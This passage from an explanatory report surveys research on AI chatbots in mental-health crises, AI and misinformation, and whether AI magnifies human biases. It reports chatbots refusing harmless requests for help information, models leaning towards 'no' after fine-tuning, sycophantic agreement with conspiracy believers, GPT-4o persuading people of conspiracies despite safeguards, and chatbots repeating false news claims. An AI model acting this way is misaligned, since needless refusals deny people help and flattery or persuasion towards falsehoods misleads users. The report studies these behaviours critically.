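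Part of that difference may come from people expecting treatment to work, because those on the waiting list knew they weren't getting any. Researchers also monitored the conversations so that they could step in, but nobody does this for most people who confide in ChatGPT. The trial lasted a month and had 210 participants, which is far too small to detect an effect on suicide. It shows that a chatbot can help with common symptoms under supervision, but not that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for someone in crisis.

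### How chatbots respond to a crisis

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 30 questions about suicide, asking each question 100 times. Clinicians had sorted the questions by how dangerous a direct answer might be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the most dangerous group and always answered those in the safest. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered directly did not follow the clinicians' ranking. They sometimes refused harmless requests for information about getting help, and those refusals could also hurt someone.

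OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules in its automated tests rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania and from 77% to 91% for suicide.

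The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. An older model is bound to score poorly on questions chosen because it failed them, and a new one could do better on them without being much safer overall. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o judged that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. That is a real improvement, but the updated model still gave about half as many undesired responses as GPT-4o in the difficult conversations they reviewed. OpenAI has since replaced the updated model.

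Long conversations are harder to test than short ones. Dohnány and colleagues point out that safety tests usually use short simulated chats, while real conversations can last for days. Filters can catch an explicit statement about suicide but may miss a belief that grows slightly stronger with every message. OpenAI says its updated model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but outsiders would need to repeat that test with conversations as long as Brooks's to confirm this.

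OpenAI has also added parental controls, reminders to take breaks, easier access to crisis hotlines and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. No published study appears to have measured whether any of these reduces self-harm or delusions. Dohnány and colleagues want a central system for reporting suspected cases, modelled on the "yellow card" scheme that British doctors and patients use to report side effects of medicines. They also suggest that clinicians ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned.

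Such reports would reveal new problems sooner but wouldn't establish cause. A company could get better evidence of cause by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the rest, then comparing how many in each half later show signs of a crisis. With hundreds of millions of users, it could detect effects too small for a clinical trial to detect.

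## Has AI made people believe more falsehoods?

Nobody has shown that AI has made people in general believe more falsehoods. AI has made false content far cheaper to produce, and chatbots still make mistakes when people ask them about the news. But most false content reaches few people, and in randomised trials chatbots have corrected false beliefs as well as created them.

Many experts expected worse. In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, about 1,500 experts and policymakers ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, partly because of AI.

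### Four steps from invention to belief

To mislead people, a falsehood must be made, spread, seen and believed. AI's clearest effect has been to make falsehoods faster to produce. A fake photograph that once took an hour in Photoshop now takes a few seconds.

Falsehoods can become much cheaper to make without people believing more of them. Suppose the people of a town read 100,000 news stories a week between them, and 1,000 of those readings are of false stories. If ten false stories are going around, each is read 100 times on average, and if one reading in five convinces the reader, there are 200 new false beliefs a week. Now suppose AI raises the number of false stories to 1,000. If false stories still account for 1,000 readings, each is read once on average, and at the same rate of persuasion there are still 200 new false beliefs. The number rises only if people read false stories in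 place of true ones or are convinced by them more often.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that AI will do little to make people believe more falsehoods, mainly because there is little unmet demand for them. False stories were free and plentiful long before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user read very few of them, and a small group of very active people read most. Those people tend to distrust institutions or to be strongly partisan, and they have never had trouble finding such stories. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that supply does not limit their popularity.

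The sceptics also doubt that better fakes will matter much. Fact-checkers struggle less with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) than with real pictures taken out of context. AI can also improve honest journalism, and because people see much more reliable news than misinformation, small improvements to reliable news can offset much larger improvements to misinformation. If 95% of the news someone reads is reliable, making it 1% more convincing offsets a 19% gain in the persuasiveness of the other 5%. If 99% is reliable, the same improvement offsets a 99% gain. Simon, Altay and Mercier put the ratio of the two gains at between 20 and 100.

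That sum treats all beliefs as equally important, but a voter who has the wrong date for the election isn't helped by finding a true report about football slightly more convincing.

### What the sceptics left out

Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* that AI makes falsehoods easier to spread as well as to make, because automated accounts can share them at any scale. They cite Indiana University researchers who found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT. Such accounts could make a fringe opinion look common. But if they mostly follow one another, they produce more posts without reaching more people.

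Later evidence has only partly supported the sceptics. In 2023 they called it unproven that AI could persuade people better by personalising its arguments, and later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly supported this. They also expected persuasion to remain difficult in general, but chatbots have since changed more minds than champion debaters in typed conversations. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues then gave the sceptics some support, because an assistant that made passing political remarks had very little effect.

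Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. AI might do more damage, or more good, in a country where people have few reliable news outlets.

The sceptics deliberately did not examine in detail the falsehoods that chatbots produce by accident, because they saw no clear way for these mistakes to spread. This is the biggest gap in their argument, since a chatbot's mistake can mislead the person who asked the question even if it spreads no further. Lack of demand and attention limits the harm from fake news sites, but it offers much less protection from a chatbot's wrong answer, because the user has asked for that answer and sees it directly. The accuracy of chatbots therefore matters more than the sceptics allowed.

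### Do people or bots spread false news?

The best-known study of how falsehoods spread predates modern chatbots. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of posts on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to sort true stories from false ones. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false stories, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, and the gap remained when the researchers removed bots from the data, so human choices explained it. False stories were more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

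Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that true and false chains of the same size had almost the same shape. False stories did not travel by some special route, then. They were just somewhat more catching. A small difference of this kind can matter a great deal. If each person who shares a post prompts R other people to share it, on average, and R is below 1, the average number of people who share it in the end is:

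1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is 0.90, the total is 10 people, and if R is 0.95, it is 20. A post that is about 6% more contagious therefore reaches twice as many people. AI could greatly increase a falsehood's reach by making it slightly more appealing, and the demand argument doesn't fully answer this concern. AI could do the same for true stories, and nobody has measured which kind it helps more.

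The main sample in the 2018 study was made up of stories that fact-checkers had examined, which are more likely than ordinary news to be disputed. But the researchers got nearly the same results from a second sample that no fact-checking organisation had examined. A bigger limitation is that the study's averages don't show that a small share of people see most of the false news. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the American voters they studied on Twitter during the 2016 election accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources.

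People may also share a story without believing it. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2021), people said they would consider sharing 37% of false headlines that suited their politics, but rated only 18% of them as accurate. Some presumably wanted to amuse friends or annoy opponents. A count of retweets therefore measures sharing, the second of the four steps, but is weak evidence of belief, the fourth.

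### The elections of 2024

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, the first big test of fears about AI. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence had more effect than AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during the year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

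Counts like these include only the fakes that somebody recognised, so they would miss very convincing ones and anything in private messages. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a very large number of AI fakes, unless fact-checkers missed nearly all of them.

Some individual attempts to deceive voters were serious. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate. Catherine Connolly won the Irish presidency in 2025, days after a fake news report showed her withdrawing. The fakes may still have changed some votes, since a candidate can lose votes and still win comfortably.

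### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Deck (2026) reports this in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing an article from the journalism institute Poynter. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads.

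Spending on AI-made campaign ads grew fastest near the end. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports at least $80 million of spending on 164 ads by early September. By October 11, the Wesleyan University group had counted 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending, or about $620,000 per video, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The counts cover promotion, so campaigns were spending heavily to get cheap videos in front of voters. This fits the sceptics' view that reaching people costs more than making the content.

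The totals include any video made at least partly with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. A campaign that generates a shot of two people shaking hands instead of buying one has not misled voters about anything important. At the other extreme, an ad for Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, showed a fake version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

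More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. Many of the campaigns may have acted legally, because disclosure rules vary by state (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

No published study appears to have shown that these ads changed any votes. Campaigns spend most where races are close, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would confuse the ads' effect with the reasons for buying them. A campaign could measure the effect of using AI by choosing at random which areas see an AI ad and which see an ordinary one with the same message. Political ads usually have little effect on how people vote, and it's hard to say whether AI would make that effect larger or smaller. A fabricated speech may be more damaging than a narrator's accusation, but viewers who spot the fake may resent it. Travis Ridout,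 who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that people may absorb a false claim even when they know the ad is AI-generated.

### How accurate are chatbots about the news?

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test of chatbots as news sources in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Several answers named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

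beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* gives the 45% in its headline as the share of the time that assistants misrepresent the news. That overstates the errors of fact. Much of the 45% came from poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. An answer can be correct and badly sourced, though the user then has no easy way to check it. The broadcasters' guide for developers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), breaks inaccuracy down further into invented facts, out-of-date statements, events in the wrong order and mistaken claims about what caused what.

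One in five is a high rate, but the test has weaknesses. The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences. They tested free versions in mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced. Nobody graded radio bulletins or newspaper articles by the same rules, so the test can't show whether someone who asks a chatbot ends up worse informed than someone who gets the news another way. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

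NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, repeatedly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its August 2025 audit of ten chatbots made the trend look alarming:

| What the chatbot did | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Refused or gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled, but the share of corrections also rose, because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. Excluding refusals, the share of answers containing the false claim rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard attributed the change partly to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about breaking news but also exposes them to unreliable sites.

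Each audit uses only ten false claims, so one or two unusual claims can change a chatbot's score a lot. A third of the prompts imitate someone trying to produce misinformation. A chatbot that complies helps a propagandist but doesn't mislead the person who asked. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies that want to reduce such errors.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs a more natural test. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they are checking, just before publishing their article. Some models wrongly said that footage came from Iran or Israel, that AI-generated political banners were real, or that a fake council poster was official. The timing makes the test hard, because the fact-check that would have helped the chatbot is not yet online, but it is also when people most want to know whether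 a picture is real.

None of these tests measures what users believe after reading the answers. Trials that do measure this have had more encouraging results. In the week before the 2024 UK general election, about 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their choice. In accompanying randomised trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in misinformation about as much as internet searches did.

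### Can chatbots correct false beliefs?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, which are among the hardest falsehoods to correct. Many psychologists had thought that evidence alone could not do this. The researchers asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated one misleading and the rest true.

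In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time to find out why the original conversation worked. The first of their two experiments, with 1,290 people, compared it with seven variations. The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. The only change that greatly weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade people without using evidence or arguments.

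The second experiment, with 903 people, found that a single message tailored to the person's reasons also worked. Its control group chatted with the AI about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The control group matters because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing has changed their minds.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI succeeds mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence, and that people might do equally well if they had the same evidence. Few people have it, since someone who knows a lot about the moon landings may know nothing about vaccines. A chatbot can answer a believer's particular reasons on either subject.

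Other trials support the result. According to Velez and colleagues, a living (continually updated) review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg found that conversations with AI reduced conspiracy belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 33rd.

Chatbots can also persuade people to believe falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to do so, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new belief. True claims seem to have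 some advantage, but only when the chatbot has to stick to them. Pushing a model to be more persuasive can also make it less accurate.

A more basic problem is that researchers in the successful trials told the chatbot to disagree with believers. Outside an experiment, a believer has to raise the subject first, and may ask a leading question that a sycophantic chatbot may go along with. Believers in these experiments trusted AI about as much as non-believers did, which is promising, but they were paid participants. It is still unknown how often people in ordinary life take a conspiracy theory to a chatbot and come away believing it less.

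### Can people tell what is fake?

People are poor at recognising AI-generated media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio and 53% for images. The systems that made those fakes are now old, so people may well do worse with fakes from current systems. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) also found considerable uncertainty across text, images and other media, but the studies it covered differed too much to combine into one figure.

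Telling people to be more suspicious can backfire when fakes are rare. Suppose someone watches 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake, and spots 60% of the fakes but mistakes 40% of the real videos for fakes. They will reject 12 fake videos and 392 real ones, so about 97% of the videos they reject will be real. A more suspicious viewer would catch more fakes but reject even more real videos.

This average also matters less than it seems to, because most people judge a video partly by who posted it and whether any news outlet has reported the event. Experiments that show a clip with no context remove those clues.

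### The liar's dividend

If people know that any video could be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. Legal scholars named this benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others accused opponents of a smear.

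Both kinds of response raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports, but calling the scandal fake had little or no effect when participants saw video of it. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

That result may not last, because the experiments took place before anyone could generate a convincing video by typing a sentence. Scepticism towards deepfakes and other visual misinformation has also grown over time, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, a summary of a 2026 meta-analysis. This scepticism protects people from fake videos but could also make real ones easier to deny. Checking whether the result still holds would require repeating the video experiments.

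Sceptics reply that the liar's dividend doesn't depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before today's video generators existed, and Simon, Altay and Mercier think partisanship and trust in the speaker decide whether such a denial works. This seems right about why supporters accept a denial, but it also has to be at least barely possible that the recording is fake, and AI makes that possible for nearly any recording.

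### Do labels and provenance marks work?

A meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, covering 24 publications with 33,801 participants, found that labels identifying AI content made AI misinformation seem slightly less credible on average. The effect varied widely with the label's design and the type of media. Giving people correct information before they saw the falsehood worked more consistently.

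*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people, that tested ways to counter a misleading AI-written article. Warning people in advance about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer did not help either, and the article was just as influential when people thought a human had written it. Explaining afterwards what was wrong with the article did reduce its influence, but only the warning and the explanation together removed it completely. People apparently need to be told which claim is false, not only that the article was made with AI.

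AI labels also make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on only some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. If most AI campaign ads are unlabelled, voters who are used to seeing labels might mistake those ads for real footage.

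A provenance mark is a digitally signed record that a camera or an AI tool attaches to a file, showing where the file came from and how it has been edited. Anyone with the right software can check whether the record has been altered. But viewers may never see it, because a screenshot doesn't preserve the record and many platforms remove it or don't display it. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real.

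Provenance records can mislead people even when they are visible. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and the UK a simulated social media feed with these records. The records helped people doubt deceptive images, but incomplete or invalid ones sometimes led people to disbelieve images that weren't deceptive. Propagandists can also use tools that attach no record, so a missing record doesn't show whether a video is real or fake. Provenance records may be more useful to honest people, such as a photographer who needs to prove that a picture of a real event is not AI-generated.

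## Does AI magnify human failings or create new ones?

AI magnifies some human failings, corrects others, and adds a few that people hardly have. Some biases that researchers call new are old ones that harm different people. A system used by many organisations can also cause a kind of harm that recruiters or judges working separately rarely could, even if it makes no more mistakes than they did.

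### Three views of AI and human failings

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI systems to mirrors in *The AI Mirror* (2024). In her view, a language model produces an image of human thought without thinking, just as a mirror produces an image of a body without having a body. The image exaggerates whatever was most common in the training data and leaves out people who rarely appear in it, so a society that relies on the image for guidance will tend to repeat its own past. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar argument about scoring software in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), writing that "Big Data processes codify the past."

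Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, argues in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology mainly magnifies the intentions and abilities people already have, which he calls the "law of amplification". In his experience, computers helped Indian schools that had good teachers and did little for badly run ones. The law applies to strengths as well as failings, so AI should help most in hospitals that are already careful.

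Marin-Llobet and colleagues agree that AI magnifies human bias, but they argue that models also have biases that don't come from their training data, such as a preference for AI-written text and prejudices about groups that researchers invented. If they are right, cleaner data won't be enough to remove bias.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of the medical algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness, is more hopeful. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan compares that study with an earlier one in which employers called back fictitious applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names. The employers' bias took months to measure, and nobody knew how to remove it. In the medical study, the researchers could examine the algorithm's scores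 for thousands of patients and then build a less biased version. Mullainathan argues that people can inspect and change algorithms more easily than they can change one another, but doesn't claim that algorithms are fair.

### Judges and the bail algorithm

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could correct human failings comes from New York City's courts. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

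In simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in missed appearances. It could also have done this while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges see things that the records leave out, such as whether a defendant's family has come to court. The researchers partly addressed these problems by using the fact that cases reach lenient and strict judges more or less by chance. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, and found that it chose better than stricter judges did. But the 24.7% and 41.9% estimates also depend on assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with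 similar records.

A simulation also assumes that judges would do what the algorithm recommends. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a simpler risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that over time judges returned to their old habits.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting missed appearances. It did better than the judges, presumably because it was consistent and they were not. Consistency removes random mistakes, but it can also magnify a slight human bias by turning it into a rule, as happened with the network that classified too many faces as sad.

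### What would decide between these views?

Researchers need to give people and AI the same task and compare their errors:

| Result of the comparison | What it supports |
|---|---|
| People make the error, and the system makes it more | AI magnifies a human failing |
| People don't make the error, but the system does | AI adds a failing |
| People make the error, and the system makes it less | AI corrects a human failing |

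One medical study found that AI models' biases can be stronger or weaker than doctors', or run in the opposite direction. Wang and Redelmeier, whose work Petrova (2025) describes in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. It recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the description gave survival rates, but 12% of the time when it gave the equivalent death rates. This gap of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34-point gap among doctors in earlier studies. But GPT-4 almost always took account of how common a disease was when it interpreted a screening test, which doctors often fail to do. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the framing effect, and some of its biases were the reverse of people's. For example, it became less likely to order a test when pressed to order one. Both models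 are now old, and the doctors had answered similar but not identical questions.

Comparing a model with humans doesn't show where its errors came from. Models learn from descriptions of human behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and psychologists have published thousands of papers describing biases. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this and found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed the crowd even when the prompt made clear that the crowd's behaviour did not reveal what people preferred. They suggest that research on human bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when models learn from it. To show that a bias is new, researchers also need to look for its source, for instance by comparing the model before and after a stage of training.

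### Saying no to both questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how people and language models respond to moral dilemmas. In the first of four studies, they gave the same 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas about sacrificing one's own interests to help the group. Other dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, as in decisions about assisted suicide or whistleblowing. People often prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm they cause by acting, a tendency called omission bias, and the models showed this bias more strongly.

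The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model might advise against leaving a meeting to help a roommate, and also against staying. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

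Omission bias in AI models looks like a magnified human failing in some dilemmas but not in others. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models in the Reddit study showed the bias while the people did not. Models can apparently extend a human bias to situations where people don't have it.

Language models' lean towards "no" is better evidence of a new failing. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, so a model that magnified this tendency would answer "yes" too often. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models for this tendency and instead found a lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

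Cheung and colleagues traced the source by comparing versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text showed neither omission bias nor the lean towards "no", while the chatbot version, which had gone through further training, showed both. The human text the model learned from probably contained some omission bias, but the later training seems to have brought these patterns out. That training relies partly on human ratings, so people are still part of the explanation, though raters who see one answer at a time can't notice when two answers contradict each other.

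Huang (2026) examined the problem in ten newer models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials. The study measures each bias on a scale from −1 to 1, with the strongest possible bias at either end. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 towards "no". Nearly all of it came from a preference for the word "no" itself (−0.70) and for the option printed last (−0.21), with no clear bias towards disapproving of the proposed action. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked unbiased on the usual test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing whatever the question proposed, which is much closer to the human failing.

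Most of these distortions disappeared when the models stated a decision in their own words. The tendency to answer "no" therefore matters most where software uses a model's one-word verdict, such as on whether to approve a claim, and less where a person reads a full answer.

### A taste for AI-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to recommend. They did the same with abstracts of scientific papers and summaries of films. Each pair appeared in both orders. They also asked people to choose, without saying who had written the texts. For texts by GPT-4, the results were:

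| Type of text | Models chose the AI-written version | People chose the AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

For abstracts and films, the models may have magnified a preference that people share, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote clearly. Magnification can't explain the results for advertisements. If people slightly preferred the human-written version, magnifying their taste would have made the models prefer it more strongly, but the models strongly preferred the AI-written one.

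The human figures are the weak part of this comparison. They come from 13 research assistants, six for each type of text, who could also say they had no preference. A few more people who liked GPT-4's style could have changed the 36% considerably.

Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and confirmed the main result, but found no sign that models favour their own writing the way people favour their own group. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The test could have missed a preference of less than about three points, but that is far smaller than the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's advertisements.

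So the models seem to favour the same kind of prose. People do something similar when they trust an applicant with the right accent or a polished covering letter. But the models' preference puts people at a disadvantage for writing their own letters, which no earlier prejudice did. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for AI writing help because AI assistants would otherwise pass them over.

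### Prejudice about groups that don't exist

In Wu and colleagues' study of invented groups, models played a hiring game. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job such as doctor or janitor by choosing one of four applicants, each from a different group (the Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki). It was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model was not told this.

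Suppose the first doctor is a Tufa and does well. Another Tufa then seems the safest choice for the next medical job and will probably also do well, so the player never finds out that a Weki would have been just as good. After 40 rounds, the player has Tufa working as doctors and Weki as janitors.

The researchers measured this sorting on a scale from 0, where every group's hires are spread evenly over four types of job, to 2, where each group does only one type. Random hiring scored 0.25, because chance rarely spreads 40 hires perfectly evenly. People who had played the game in an earlier study scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

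The models could not have read prejudices about the Tufa on the internet, and the groups they favoured changed from one run to the next, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues are right that the bias was not in the training data. But people form the same bias in the same way. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) had already explained stereotypes as a result of too little exploration. The models' prejudices are new, but they come from an old human habit that is stronger in the models.

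A model that sorts people by group loses nothing by the standard it was given, because any way of hiring would succeed about 36 times out of 40. Wu and colleagues got the best results by changing the goal to include a bonus for variety, worth a full point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the second, and so on. Almost every model then sorted groups less than random hiring would, although Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair worked less well. If groups really differed in education, a bonus like this could reduce the number of successful hires.

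### Do better models have fewer human failings?

Although newer and larger models sorted the invented groups more unequally, other human failings are weaker in more capable models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found classic errors of judgement in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models generally made fewer of these errors.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with herding, the tendency to follow the crowd. The researchers had 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs, in most cases after seeing how many recommendations each song already had. They compared the results with a well-known experiment in which people downloaded songs. On average, seeing the counts moved the models about nine times as far from their independent choices as it had moved people. When the list also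 put popular songs first, the ratio was about four. In that condition, GPT-5 came close to the human result, while a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, strayed more than eight times as far. These ratios are rough because the people heard music and the models read lyrics.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a model with fewer human biases isn't necessarily a better adviser. Even a model that answered at random would show no framing effect.

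### What scale adds

One of the largest differences between people and software is how often their errors fall on the same person, which average error rates don't show. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system, and it scores each applicant the same way every time, the chance is one in five.

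| Errors across the ten employers | Good applicants whom each employer rejects | Good applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Half shared, half independent | 20% | 1 in 10 |
| Fully shared | 20% | 1 in 5 |

In every row, a good applicant gets an average of eight offers and two rejections. With shared errors, though, one applicant in five gets no offers and the rest get ten each. The middle row shows that applicants can be shut out even when employers don't all use the same system. If 10% of good applicants have an unusual CV that every system misreads, every employer will reject them.

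Human errors also overlap. Recruiters who share a prejudice against an accent will reject many of the same people, so the question is whether AI errors overlap more than human errors do. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same job market.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a system can even hurt the employers. When two firms hire in turn from the same applicants using one ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, the recruiter would judge the applicants independently and might spot a good one whom the algorithm underrated. Each firm may still do better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, because the algorithm is more accurate than its recruiter. Both then adopt it, and together they can end up with worse employees than if neither had. *Monoculture Robust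 Learning* (2026) attributes this to correlated failures, which can outweigh the benefit of a better score.

In *Picking on the Same Person?*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI systems that share training data or models tend to fail the same people. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people than systems trained on different data. The results were mixed when systems shared a large general-purpose model but developers adapted it differently, so buying from one supplier doesn't always produce identical mistakes.

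### Do different models make the same mistakes?
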